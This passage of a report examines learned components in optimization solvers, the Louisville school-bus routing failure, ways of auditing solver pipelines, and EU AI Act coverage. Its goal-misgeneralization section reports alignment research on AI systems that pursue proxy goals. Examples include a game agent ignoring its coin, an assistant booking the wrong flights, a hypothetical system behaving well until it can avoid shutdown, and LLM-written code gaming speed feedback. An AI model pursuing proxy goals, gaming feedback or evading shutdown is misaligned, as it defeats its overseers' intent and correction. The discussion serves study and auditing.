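Lee and colleagues' method transferred best among the decision-focused methods. It removes from the ordinary prediction error the part that cannot affect the decision under the currently binding constraints. For problems like these two, it then adds a little of that part back to keep training from stalling. This addition may explain the better transfer, since it still penalizes the model slightly for errors in currently irrelevant costs, but Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

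A third task, choosing investments among large American companies, gives little support to either side. Lee and colleagues forbade bets on falling prices during training, then allowed them. Training for accuracy gave the lowest regret, but every method's regret was above 100%, so none of the predictions was much use.

These results favour decision-focused training for a company whose constraints stay fixed, but suggest it is risky for one that moves its depots. The test changed only the constraints, not the way costs arise. *3D-Learning* (2026) addresses changes in costs. It notes that standard decision-focused learning still performs poorly on unfamiliar data, and instead trains for the worst case among plausible distributions that a generative model helps define. Some cost changes need no response. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) measures a shift by the regret of keeping the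 old decisions, which is zero if, for example, every road becomes 30% slower.

Another option is to keep updating the model during use. In simulations in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), models that kept learning from the true costs after each decision beat online versions of both accuracy training and SPO+, in stable and in changing conditions. That method assumes the decision maker sees the full costs afterwards, but a delivery company sees travel times only for the roads its vans used. If the model underestimates the travel time on a slow road, the solver sends a van there and the next update corrects the error, whereas an overestimate for a fast road can stay in the model indefinitely because no van goes there.

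## Learned components in commercial use, and the Louisville bus-routing failure

In the experiments above, researchers chose and installed the learned components. A company that buys a general-purpose solver gets the learned components its vendor has turned on, and vendors have been far more cautious. In a 2024 talk, Berthold, who works for the maker of Xpress, listed about fifty research papers on learning for optimization and said that only a few of the methods had become defaults in general-purpose solvers.

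### What general solvers switch on

The first was a classifier in CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver, for problems whose objective multiplies variables together. Suppose the van company earns a bonus of 3 for loading parcels A and B together, which adds 3AB to the objective. The solver can work with the product directly or replace it with a new yes-or-no variable z and the constraints z ≤ A, z ≤ B and z ≥ A + B − 1, which make z equal 1 when the van carries both parcels and 0 otherwise. Both versions have the same best load. Replacing the products makes the objective linear, but a problem with 100 yes-or-no variables can contain 4,950 products, each with its own z.

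Lodi writes in the Mathematical Optimization Society newsletter that nobody understands mathematically when the replacement helps, although it can determine whether the solver finishes at all. Lodi, Bonami and Zarpellon solved each training problem with and without the replacement and trained a classifier to predict the better version. CPLEX has used this method by default since version 12.10.

Xpress uses a learned model, a linear regression, to choose between the two scaling methods described earlier. Its three inputs measure how widely the sizes of the numbers vary in the constraints, the objective and the right-hand sides. FICO trained it on thousands of customers' problems. On a set of numerically difficult problems, it led to 35% fewer inconsistent results and 12% fewer solutions that violated a constraint. Berthold's team also tried neural networks and random forests, but chose the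 regression.

Another Xpress model decides whether to add cuts throughout the search tree or only at its root. Cuts deeper in the tree significantly help 45% of problems and hurt 23%. The model, a collection of regression trees trained on more than 3,000 customer problems, predicts how much faster the solver would run without these deeper cuts. In a test on 5,331 problems, it changed the solver's behaviour on 480, which ran 15% faster on average, and the gain over the whole set was 2%. Berthold presents both models as examples of how modern solvers make decisions, but does not say outright that the cut model is on by default.

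All three models make the kind of either-or choice described earlier, where a mistake mostly just slows the solver. The slowdown can still be considerable, and Berthold calls a misclassification "fatal" when the two methods differ hugely. Suppose method 1 always takes 11 seconds, while method 2 takes 10 seconds on 98 problems and an hour on the other two. A classifier that always picks method 2 is right 98% of the time but needs 8,180 seconds for all 100 problems, compared with 1,100 seconds for always picking method 1. FICO therefore trains its models to predict the factor by which the methods differ, so that two large slowdowns can outweigh 98 small gains.

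Xpress also has a learned component that informs the user instead of choosing a method. The solver can measure how sensitive a problem is to rounding errors, but the measurement is slow and off by default. The component predicts the result at the start of the solve and prints a message if the predicted sensitivity is high. The user can also look up the predicted value. On 1,558 validation problems, it flagged 128 of the 130 sensitive ones and raised 35 false alarms. A planner who sees the message can run the slow measurement or check the model's numbers.

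### Why learned branching is not a default

Lodi gave two reasons in January 2025 why learned branching had not reached general solvers. First, vendors run one default algorithm on every problem a customer submits, whereas the best learned branching rules need separate training for each problem family. Second, neural networks run best on GPUs while solvers run on CPUs, so the solver loses time moving data between them every time it branches. Vendors still develop for the default algorithm, although Lodi concedes that a company that solves the same kind of problem every day doesn't need a rule that works on everything.

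Learned cut selection has a similar record. Berthold describes a model for SCIP that picks one of eight rules for choosing cuts, based on features of the problem. It made the search trees smaller, but its average solving time was longer than the competing fixed rule's.

Gurobi 14.0, the newest commercial release, came out in November 2026. Gurobi's summary of the release lists a faster linear-programming method and new heuristics, but no learned rule for choosing splits, subproblems or cuts. This is weak evidence that the solver has no such rule, because the summary is explicitly non-exhaustive and vendors don't have to disclose how their solvers search. A customer would notice a learned search rule only as a change in speed.

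The performance figures also come from the vendors. Gurobi's *What's New* reports that version 14.0 solves mixed-integer programs 26% faster than version 13.0, averaged over a large internal library of real problems. FICO's figures for the cut model come from its own tests. Such averages are good evidence that a typical customer gains, because vendors have thousands of real problems and strong reasons to avoid complaints. They are much weaker evidence for a customer whose problems are unlike those in the library, and an outsider who cannot run the library cannot look for the few problems that became much slower.

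### Louisville, 9 August 2023

Few failures of deployed planning software have a public record. One that does is the failure of the school-bus plan at Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky. The district once had enough drivers to cover 950 routes, but by 2023 it had fewer than 600 drivers. It hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company that grew out of MIT researchers' work for Boston's schools, to redesign school start times and bus routes together so that it would need fewer buses.

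The new routes began on the first day of school. Some children were never picked up that morning, and others got home shortly before 10 p.m., according to *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023). The district cancelled more than a week of classes. It later commissioned an audit from the consulting firm Prismatic Services, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, which used 101 interviews, a survey of principals, visits to 32 schools, and the buses' GPS records.

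A learned component probably played no part in the Louisville failure. Loller and colleagues write that AlphaRoute had pitched "machine-learning technology" to school districts. But in *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*, a report by the local television station WHAS11, the company states that AI had "not once been a part of our work" with the district. Legal definitions of AI may be broader than the company's. AlphaRoute told the school board that its proposals came from algorithms and mathematical modelling. The audit's chapter on routing attributes the failure to assumptions, missing data and dates, not to a trained model.

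Louisville is therefore an example of an optimized plan used under conditions different from those it was computed for. An optimizer handles a stop time the same way whether a person typed it in or a model predicted it, so the case still suggests what can happen when a learned model supplies the numbers.

### The numbers behind the routes

AlphaRoute sent the district a list of planning questions, and the district's representative answered them in a spreadsheet. Several answers ended in question marks. AlphaRoute later entered its own values next to them.

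| Planning question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds for each stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds for each student | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 | 5 |
| Minutes to arrive before the opening bell | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Minutes to arrive before the dismissal bell | Ideally 15–20 | 0 |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes was the old target, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

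The plan had 33,363 stops a day, about half in the morning, and used 567 buses, so each bus averaged about 29 morning stops. Cutting 30 seconds from each stop removes about 15 minutes from every bus's planned morning. Cutting 5 seconds per student removes up to about 9 more, if all 62,702 eligible students ride. If the district's figures were right, the buses would still need those minutes on the road.

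The true stop times may differ from both columns, because the question marks suggest that the district's representative did not know the figures then in use. AlphaRoute also lowered the limit on students per bus from 66 to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools, which made it harder to save buses. Prismatic Services concludes that AlphaRoute's other changes made it easier to find a plan with few buses, but probably made that plan harder for drivers to complete.

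Another input was wrong in the opposite direction. The district gave AlphaRoute a list of students eligible for a bus, not those who rode one, and one district leader described relying on "gut feeling" about ridership. If many eligible students don't ride, the plan reserves unused seats and uses more buses than necessary. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the board had approved the start times.

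The district allowed buses to arrive up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after dismissal. Some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this allowance only in exceptional cases, but a draft from January 2023 lists it as a general rule. An optimizer that minimizes buses will use the allowance wherever that saves a bus. Prismatic Services later counted 335 cases in which one bus had to serve two or more schools with the same afternoon dismissal time. Each time, the bus was bound to be late for every school after the first.

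Unsafe stops could arise in the same way. One stop required two students to cross Bardstown Road, a large road, at a point without a crosswalk. Others sent children through commercial areas without continuous sidewalks. A limit on walking distance doesn't exclude any of these walks. Aaron Schecter of the University of Georgia studies how people overtrust automated systems but had not examined AlphaRoute's software. He told Loller and colleagues that long early-morning walks to stops might have been "algorithmically correct" even though no parent would want them.

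### How delays spread

Before 2023, most drivers made two runs each morning. By January 2024, 382 of the 554 morning buses made three or more, and 324 of the 564 afternoon buses made four or more. A driver who falls behind on the first run starts the second one late, and a plan designed to save buses leaves little time to catch up.

The GPS records from 9 August fit this explanation. Among arrivals with data, 55% were on time at schools starting at 7:40, 26% at those starting at 8:40 and 18% at those starting at 9:40. Overall, 68% of morning arrivals were late. In the afternoon, 16% of arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. The district had not set up the GPS boundaries around its schools properly, so some of the recorded lateness may be false, but probably not most of it.

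First-day confusion can't be the whole explanation either. In a Prismatic Services survey four months later, 56% of principals at the earliest-starting schools said their last morning bus arrived by the opening bell, compared with none at the latest-starting schools. Visits to 12 schools in January found at least one late bus at 10 of them, although in these visits the problem looked similar at all three main start times.

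The district used fewer buses, but they drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than its buses had a year earlier. AlphaRoute had planned most morning and afternoon runs separately, so the afternoon routes no longer retraced the morning ones. It told the auditors that matching them would require 10% more buses, but gave no evidence for that figure. Prismatic Services thinks the separate planning, which the district had approved, was probably one of the main causes of the extra miles, along with reduced use of transfer depots.

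### Changes after the routes were made

The district normally finished reviewing its routes by 1 July. In 2023 it originally expected AlphaRoute's routes in March for most students and in May for special education. AlphaRoute delivered an initial solution on 8 May, bus routes on 10 July and, according to the auditors, final routes around 17 July, a little over three weeks before school started. A company representative told the auditors that the July routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete".

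AlphaRoute disputes this timeline. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News, the newsroom of Louisville's public radio, that the May delivery was "intended to be the final routing package" and that the district then asked for another solution based on new student data. Emails obtained by LPM News show that the district sent data files for a "Final Scenario" on 13 June and that the plans were ready on 7 July. Prismatic Services replies that the May files were incomplete and were meant to let staff look at the placement of stops. In both accounts, the inputs changed in June and the plan arrived too late for anyone to test it thoroughly.

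The inputs changed again when district staff added about 5,000 stops, an increase of 15%, between the July delivery and the first day of school. AlphaRoute says that staff did not update the travel times on some of these routes or adjust the later trips of the same buses. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, agreed that the district "did not properly add the time" drivers needed. He said the former schedule had some room for error and the new one had none.

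The added stops probably don't fully explain the delays. Half of them were in the morning, between four and five per bus. Even at a minute each, they would add less than five minutes of stopping. Driving to the new stops would add more, and some buses surely got many more new stops than others. But if the district's original figures were close to the truth, halving the stop and boarding times cut up to 24 minutes from each bus's planned time.

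The most disputed question in the case is why staff added the stops. Prismatic Services argues that the original plan was incomplete and staff were repairing it. It estimates that staff added 3,000 stops for 1,500 students who had kept places at their old schools after the boundaries changed, 1,250 for students who had only a morning or only an afternoon stop, and 768 to fill smaller gaps, including two schools that it says AlphaRoute had almost entirely left out. Hanlon called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students lacked a stop.

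The auditors' estimates are somewhat doubtful. They add up to 5,018 stops out of a total increase of 5,026, which leaves only eight for the newly enrolled students and the parents' requests that Pollio blamed for the additions. They also seem to count a separate stop for each student without one, although neighbours usually share a stop. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell the auditors how many stops staff had added for each reason, so the record doesn't show how complete the plan was.

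### What the district could see

The district had warnings before the buses began running. Coordinators in the transportation department found problems as soon as they could view the routes in mid-July, and then worked 35 days in a row to fix them. Several days before school started, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. In the survey, 77% of principals said they had had "many concerns" when they first saw the routes.

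When changes would have been easier, the district saw mostly summaries. In January 2023, AlphaRoute sent proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road at each time of day. The company described one solution as needing about 570 buses, with "longer walking distances" and a "longer time on bus". The district did not receive the number of students affected, the distances or the length of each bus's working day. District leaders had also largely excluded the transportation department from planning, partly because they thought its staff lacked experience or would not be objective.

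Even an optimality gap of zero would not have shown the district whether its planning numbers were right. Checking them required someone who knew how long a stop takes and which roads a child can cross.

### Disputes over the audit

AlphaRoute also challenges the auditor's independence. The auditor, Prismatic Services, advises school districts on start times and routing. Its audit compares Louisville several times with Anne Arundel County in Maryland, where the firm has worked on the routes. Its founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that the firm "sells neither algorithms nor routing software" and had disclosed the Maryland work in its bid. The concern is still reasonable, since several Louisville board members said after hearing the findings that they would like the firm's help with the next year's routes.

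LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) describes the 16-page response the company sent the board. The company repeated its objections about the dates and the two schools, and complained that the audit published images of AlphaRoute's software that could help competitors. Prieto said that interviews, emails and documents supported every statement, and that the company had left many findings undisputed.

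The district objected more to the proposed remedy than to the diagnosis. Rob Fulk, who became chief operations officer after the failure, called Prieto's claim that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false". Fulk also rejected the suggestion that gradual improvements could avoid service cuts, saying "we have trimmed about as much as we possibly can". The district later stopped providing buses to magnet schools.

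Anne Arundel County has about as many eligible students (64,085) as Louisville and a larger area, and it uses 519 buses with only three start times. Its planners used actual ridership to assign more students to a bus than it has seats, knowing that some would not ride. This suggests that Louisville's task was feasible with the drivers it had, but the comparison is limited because the same firm worked on one plan and audited the other.

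The Louisville case alone also cannot separate the causes of the failure, because the new school boundaries, start times and routes all began on the same day, with too few drivers, and nobody ran the old routes alongside the new ones for comparison. The case does show that an optimized plan can reach a public launch with stop times half as long as the district's own uncertain estimates.

Other AlphaRoute customers also reported problems. Columbus, Ohio, began using the company's routes in the fall of 2022 but went back to its previous software in the middle of the year because it could not adjust the routes quickly enough. Cincinnati said that it was dissatisfied and "had to reroute and physically evaluate each stop". The company's website listed Providence, Rhode Island, as a partner, but Providence told reporters that it had considered a proposal and chosen something else. Journalists found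 these cases by calling the districts on the company's list, which did not mention the problems.

AlphaRoute's founders most often cited their success in Boston, which was real but narrower than the publicity suggested. News reports at the time credited the MIT researchers with removing 50 buses and saving $5 million. But Boston never adopted the start times they recommended, and its transportation officials checked and altered the routes before using them.

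## What an audit can detect, and whether these are alignment failures

An auditor who reviews a planning system usually receives the solver's status, the value of the plan, the optimality gap, the running time and a log of the search. Suppose the van has a capacity of 10, so its best load is B and C, worth 31. Depending on what went wrong that morning, the record could look like this:

| What happened | Status | Reported value | Reported gap | Harm |
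|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | OPTIMAL | 31 | 0% | None |
| A bad learned branching rule used up the time limit | Time limit | 20 | 39% | A load worth 11 less |
| A learned rule stopped the search at the first load | Stopped early | 20 | 39%, if the software shows it | A load worth 11 less |
| A learned filter fixed parcel A before the solve | OPTIMAL | 20 | 0% | A load worth 11 less |
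| A language model added a limit of one parcel | OPTIMAL | 20 | 0% | A load worth 11 less |
| A model predicted that parcel A weighs 5 | OPTIMAL | 36 | 0% | An overloaded van |

The timeout is the easiest failure to spot. A slow search that still finishes is harder to judge, because the morning's problem may have been difficult. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs running times from earlier months and a run of the default branching rule on the same problem.

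The last three failures leave a record as clean as the correct run's. Running time can mislead, because a solver with fewer options usually finishes sooner. The log normally lists the size of the problem the solver received. Comparing that size with the company's own count of parcels would reveal a deleted parcel, but not a wrong weight or a filter that keeps a variable in the problem and fixes it to one value.

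People who build optimization models rely mostly on human judgement to catch such errors. In *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 of them, in fields such as manufacturing, logistics and healthcare, and found that they validate models largely by inspecting the results and asking stakeholders for criticism. This works well for a plan that looks wrong, such as one with a bus stop that makes children cross a main road, but badly for a feasible plan that is 3% too expensive, because nobody sees the cheaper plan.

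### Checks that expose the hidden failures

The most direct check is to re-solve a sample of past problems with the learned component switched off. If the result is better, the component did harm. This takes the computing time the component saved, which a company can usually spare at night, though some full problems are too large to finish.

Rare failures take a long time to find this way. If a filter removes the best plan on 5% of mornings, an auditor who re-solves one random morning a week needs 59 weeks for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If it happens on 1% of mornings, the auditor needs almost six years. Choosing mornings that look unusual would probably find failures sooner. Re-solving past problems also cannot show what the filter will do after next month's depot move. Learned costs cannot be switched off, because without predicted travel times the solver has no problem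 to solve.

A version that takes less computation restores only the deleted options and starts from the finished plan. The auditor gives the solver the full problem, with the plan as its incumbent, and sets a time limit. Any better plan proves that the reduction did harm. If the solver finds none, the remaining gap is an upper bound on the company's possible loss, but that bound may be loose.

Some checks don't need a known correct answer. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) test optimization models that a language model has written from a description in words. Each number in the description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and a correct model must respond predictably when that number changes. For example, more capacity can never make the best plan worse. If all requirements are zero, the cost must be zero.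 If two parcels swap all their numbers, the best value must stay the same.

Swapping the weights and values of parcels A and B would expose the error in the van's filter. After the swap, A weighs 5 and is worth 16, while B weighs 6 and is worth 20. The filter still forces A into the van, but C now fits beside it, so the solver reports a total of 31 instead of 20. A correct pipeline would report the same total both times, so the auditor learns that something is wrong without knowing the best load. A filter that had learned to load the heaviest parcel, whatever its name, would pass this test and still be wrong.

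Li and Hai ran their tests on 326 correct models and got no false alarms. An earlier method, which raises an alarm whenever an extreme change to a number moves the result by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of the same models, because changing a capacity that has room to spare may not affect a correct model's result. The new tests found 56.1% of the planted core errors, using about 25 solver runs per model, each taking milliseconds. They also found 40.4% of the planted errors that leave the optimal value unchanged, which comparing the result with the right answer cannot detect.

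The tests cannot catch every error, and Li and Hai prove some of their limits. No such test can detect a missing constraint that never affects the plan during testing, and most cannot detect a number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as a time in the wrong unit. The language model's one-parcel limit would also pass the capacity and swap tests, because the faulty model's best value stays at 20, no worse than before, when the van's capacity is raised, and is also unchanged when A and B are swapped.

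Avoiding false alarms also depends on assigning the right role to each number. When a language model assigned the roles, its misreadings caused many alarms. Among flagged optimization models with the correct optimal value, only 23.2% of alarms pointed to a real structural defect, although a further consistency check removed most of the false alarms.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

To audit learned costs, an auditor has to compare predicted and actual costs for the plans that the solver chose. In the earlier example with 100 equally good plans, an ordinary accuracy test shows no bias, although the chosen plan costs much more than predicted. An auditor who calculates the average error separately for chosen plans will see this underestimate, and after a few weeks can tell it from chance. Detecting wrong constraints also requires measurement, such as weighing the loaded van or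 timing the furnace.

This check needs reliable records of what happened, and it covers only roads the company's vans have driven, so it misses roads that the solver avoids because the model overestimates their travel times. To check those roads, the company could buy travel times from an outside source or occasionally send a van down a road that the model predicts will be slow. Both options cost money, and the second deliberately makes some routes longer.

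Tests on deliberately shifted problems can reveal failures before those shifts occur in use. The auditor moves the depot, changes the vans or narrows the delivery windows, then compares the pipeline's plans with a reference. This requires a reference solve for each problem and time from someone who knows which changes are likely. The choice of changes matters a great deal, since the policies in the *MixRoute* tests did far worse on some layouts than on others.

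Researchers have tried to automate the search for harmful changes. *Promoting Generalization for Exact Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation* (2023) trains the learned parts of branch-and-bound solvers on problems altered to be difficult for them. It reports that solvers with learned parts can take considerably longer than traditional ones on unfamiliar problems, particularly after training on few examples, which is a concern for companies with short records. But an automated search can produce problems that no company would meet. For branching rules, making small changes to the scores, as Cheng and Basu suggest, is a less demanding test.

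Monitoring the inputs takes almost no computation because it requires no extra solves. If every past van held 11 units, an alert for values outside the historical range would stop the filter the first morning a van held 10. Simple range checks miss new combinations of familiar values, like the wine with both high acidity and a high pH, and changes in how inputs relate to results, such as those caused by a worn heating element. They also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as an equal slowdown on every road.

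In pipelines with a safe fallback, an audit can also track how often they use it. For example, it can count how often the bus-scheduling solver of Morabit and colleagues has to return to its complete network. A company that runs a learned solver and a default solver side by side can count how often the default does better. If that share rises from 5% to 40% in a month, the problems have probably changed. An unchecked filter needs such a count most, but it can't provide one because it has no fallback.

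Machine-written solvers could offer something similar. Koganti and colleagues have the language model hypothesize what the example problems have in common and write a short analysis program that measures it. The solver then uses the resulting summary. A company could rerun the analysis on each week's problems and return to a general solver when the summary changes. Koganti and colleagues did not test this and leave robustness to shift for future work.

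### What the audit guidance covers

There appears to be no published guidance specifically for exact solvers with learned components. The nearest documents cover either models or machine learning in general, and an auditor has to combine them.

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on producing reliable analysis, comes closest. It covers operational research, the field that includes optimization, and "prescriptive" models, which recommend what to do. It requires an assurer who is independent of the analyst, and it expects a log that records each assumption, its reliability and who approved it. With such a log, whoever approved Louisville's stop times would have seen the question marks in them.

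For black-box models, the Government Analysis Function recommends automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and regular reviews for data drift. Its definition of a black box includes proprietary software, so a commercial solver counts as one even without a learned component. The guidance also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use an analysis without reviewing it. For a learned filter, an event such as the purchase of new vans would be a more useful trigger for review than a date.

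The UK National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) includes several of the checks described above. It advises reviewers to compare past outputs with actual results and to try extreme inputs. It also advises them to consider reviewing any model that supplies data to the one under review, which is the right advice for learned travel times.

The National Audit Office suggests recalculating a model independently in different software. This can mislead an auditor who receives the van problem after the filter has run, because a second solver will also return 20 with a gap of zero, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The recalculation has to start from the list of parcels.

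Audit guidance for machine learning tends to cover only the learned model. The audit catalogue in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It would cover a branching rule that imitates strong branching but not one that learns by trial and error, and it doesn't cover how a solver uses a prediction. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) adapts a standard procedure for auditing information systems, with planning, fieldwork and reporting, and recommends repeating it continuously because learned systems change often. That advice also suits solvers, but the procedure doesn't specify which technical checks to run.

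Research surveys have a similar gap. Kimiaei and colleagues cover only methods that keep the guarantee of global optimality, so they leave out unchecked reductions. They list generalization and explainability as open problems.

### Goal misgeneralization

AI alignment research studies whether AI systems pursue the aims people intended. One way they can fail is goal misgeneralization, and the best-known example comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

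The program was still skilled but no longer pursued the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which a program under shift gets stuck or acts at random. To separate the two formally, they ask whether the behaviour is better explained by a process that seeks some reward or by a fixed set of reactions with no goal. If reward-seeking is the better explanation and the program still scores badly on the real task, its goal has misgeneralized.

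They name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and there must be a proxy, a substitute aim that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. They expect programs to learn proxies that are simpler than the real aim or that give more frequent feedback.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any learning system. Their examples have to show three things:

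1. The system behaves well in training and badly in use.
2. It visibly keeps its capabilities.
3. Its behaviour in use is close to the best possible for some other, non-trivial task.

The system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little retraining. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which the training feedback is correct but fits more than one goal, from specification gaming, in which the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing.

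### The case that solvers show it

An example from the same work is almost a solver with learned costs. An assistant learns a customer's weights for price, stops and night travel from past bookings, then books the flight that scores highest. The customer likes cheap flights and dislikes stops and night travel, but took a non-stop night flight in both past bookings because every alternative had a stop. Weights that reward high prices and night travel explain those choices as well as the true weights do.

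Suppose the next list has a non-stop day flight at a price of 4 and a non-stop night flight at 9. The true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for night travel, so the day flight scores −4 and the night flight −12. The learned weights are +1, −5 and +2, so the scores are 4 and 11, and the assistant books the expensive night flight. If the list also had a night flight at 15, the assistant would book that one. An exact solver used in place of the list would prove that no flight scores higher under the learned weights.

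*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a system plans with a systematically biased learned reward, a better model of how the world works can make the results worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Likewise, when a solver's learned costs are wrong in a consistent direction, faster search and smaller optimality gaps do not help and can do harm.

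The road experiment of Lee and colleagues shows something like this. The decision-focused method SPO+ had about ten times as much regret on the new trip as on the training trip. The feedback was correct, since the training data contained the true costs, but it gave little information about roads that the best routes never used. The solver could still find the cheapest route for any costs it received, so correct costs would have led it to the right route.

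On a literal reading, this meets all three conditions of Shah and colleagues. But an exact solver meets the third too easily, because it always finds the best solution for the costs it receives, even if they are random noise. Random errors that happen to favour one road are hardly a goal. The label means more if the learned costs reflect a recognizable preference, as the flight weights do. An auditor could test whether the method memorized good routes by counting how often the chosen routes return to familiar links when better ones exist.

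Learned estimates of how promising a situation is are the other strong candidate. In Langosco and colleagues' game-playing program, the part that makes these estimates gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A planning program that uses a similar network to choose between half-built schedules could make the same kind of error, and its output would not reveal the error unless the program also kept a valid bound.

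Proxies for search effort are a weaker case. Strong branching scores do resemble the proxies that Langosco and colleagues expect programs to learn, because the scores give feedback at every split, while tree size is known only at the end. Choosing cuts that lower the bound as much as possible resembles another of their experiments, in which a program rewarded for opening chests went out of its way to collect every key, even when there were twice as many keys as chests. Lowering the bound helps finish the proof, as a key helps open a chest.

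In a solver, however, developers deliberately choose these proxies and train models on them. In Cheng and Basu's construction, a model predicts bound improvement perfectly and the search tree still becomes enormous. The model has done what its training rewarded, so under Shah and colleagues' definition this is a specification problem. The proof also stays valid, so the company loses time, which is visible in the log.

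### The case that they do not

Most learned components in solvers are so small that attributing goals to them explains nothing more. The scaling model in Xpress has three inputs, and the branching rules in *LLM4Branch* have at most ten. Such a component picks from a fixed set of options, and wrong predictions fully explain its bad choices. One could say that the filter that always loads parcel A has the goal of loading it, but that task is trivial, so the third condition fails.

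Many of the measured failures also look like lost capability. On unfamiliar problem families, learned branching rules build larger trees or take longer than the default, and no experiment described here found them doing something else well instead. This is more like a game-playing program getting stuck than one running past the coin it was trained to collect.

The most serious concerns about goal misgeneralization assume a much more capable system than a learned branching rule. Shah and colleagues worry about a system that knows people may shut it down and behaves well until it can avoid that. A branching rule whose inputs are fractional values and past bound changes has no information about people.

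Language models that write constraints or solver code are different because they are large general systems. In the heuristic-trap study, the models got feedback on crashes and speed but not on correctness, so a fast but wrong program passed. This has the structure of specification gaming, although the errors that Wang and colleagues traced by hand were ordinary mistranslations. Any question about goals concerns the model that wrote the code, not the finished code, which is fixed and which people can read and test.

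No published study appears to have measured goal misgeneralization in the learned parts of optimization solvers. Studies of distribution shift measure solving times, tree sizes and plan quality, which can't show whether a component lost a skill or pursued the wrong goal. The original papers on goal misgeneralization don't provide this evidence either. Shah and colleagues state that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

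Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Shah and colleagues propose taking features that never changed during training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many produce the failure. For a delivery company, these could be the depot, van capacity, fleet size and delivery windows. For each change, researchers would record how often the pipeline fails openly, by returning no plan or reporting a large gap, and how often it returns a bad plan that is feasible and reported as optimal.

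They could also repeat the training with a few unusual days mixed in. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the past data and asking a person when the models disagree. In the van example, "always load A" and "load A only if B fits beside it" fit the old records equally well. They disagree at a capacity of 10, so the company would solve the full problem in that case. However, if the company requires all its models to agree, it may end up solving the full problem most mornings.

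An auditor can distinguish lost skill from a wrong aim by running the same week's problems with a short and a long time limit, carrying out some plans from each, and comparing their real costs. More computing time improves the plans if the solver is searching badly, but if it is searching well with wrong costs, more time lowers the predicted cost while the real cost stays the same or rises.

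## How the law treats learned components in optimization software

A company can choose whether to run checks like these unless a law requires them. In the European Union, the law most likely to require them is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI mainly by use, and many of its duties concern "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. Apart from separate rules for general-purpose models, the Act applies only to software that counts as an "AI system". The maker of a planning program outside that definition has no duties under the Act, even if the program's errors are expensive.

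### Which planning software is an AI system

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and produces outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may keep learning after release but need not, so a model that a vendor trained once and never updated can qualify. The element that most distinguishes AI systems from other software is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

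Under Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The recital also lists two families of techniques that let a system infer, machine learning and approaches that reason from encoded knowledge or logic.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists "search and optimisation methods" in its second family of AI techniques. Branch and bound is a search method, so even a solver with no learned part could be an AI system. But people wrote all of that solver's rules, and the Commission excludes a chess program that searches ahead with a hand-written scoring formula. Data Protection Report, a blog by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, found no clear logic separating the included systems from the excluded ones in the February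 2025 draft. Under a definition like this, AlphaRoute's statement that it used no AI in Louisville would not settle whether its software was an AI system.

### The exclusion for optimization

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines covers systems that improve mathematical optimization or accelerate established methods, a description that closely fits learned solver components. The European Commission places these systems outside the definition, including machine-learning models that speed up optimization "by providing learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". It accepts that such models can infer, but considers that they do not go beyond "basic data processing".

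In one of the Commission's two longer examples, weather forecasters use machine learning to approximate what happens inside clouds, which speeds up an established physics simulation. In the other, satellite operators use it to predict network traffic, then allocate power and bandwidth to match. The satellite example is more surprising because the prediction not only saves time but also helps determine where the bandwidth goes, much as a learned cost helps determine a delivery plan.

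However, the exclusion applies only if the models work "while maintaining performance", and the satellite system must perform about as well as established methods. The Commission does not specify which problems a developer should test, or whether the condition must still hold a year later. These gaps matter under distribution shift. Two of the solution-predicting networks that Pu and colleagues tested would have met the condition on set covering and failed it on auctions. The filter that always loads parcel A meets the condition only until the smaller van arrives.

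The word "performance" is ambiguous. In paragraph 42 it presumably means the quality of the results, while "computational performance" in paragraph 45 means speed. A filter that deletes the best plan does very well on speed, even though it makes the results worse.

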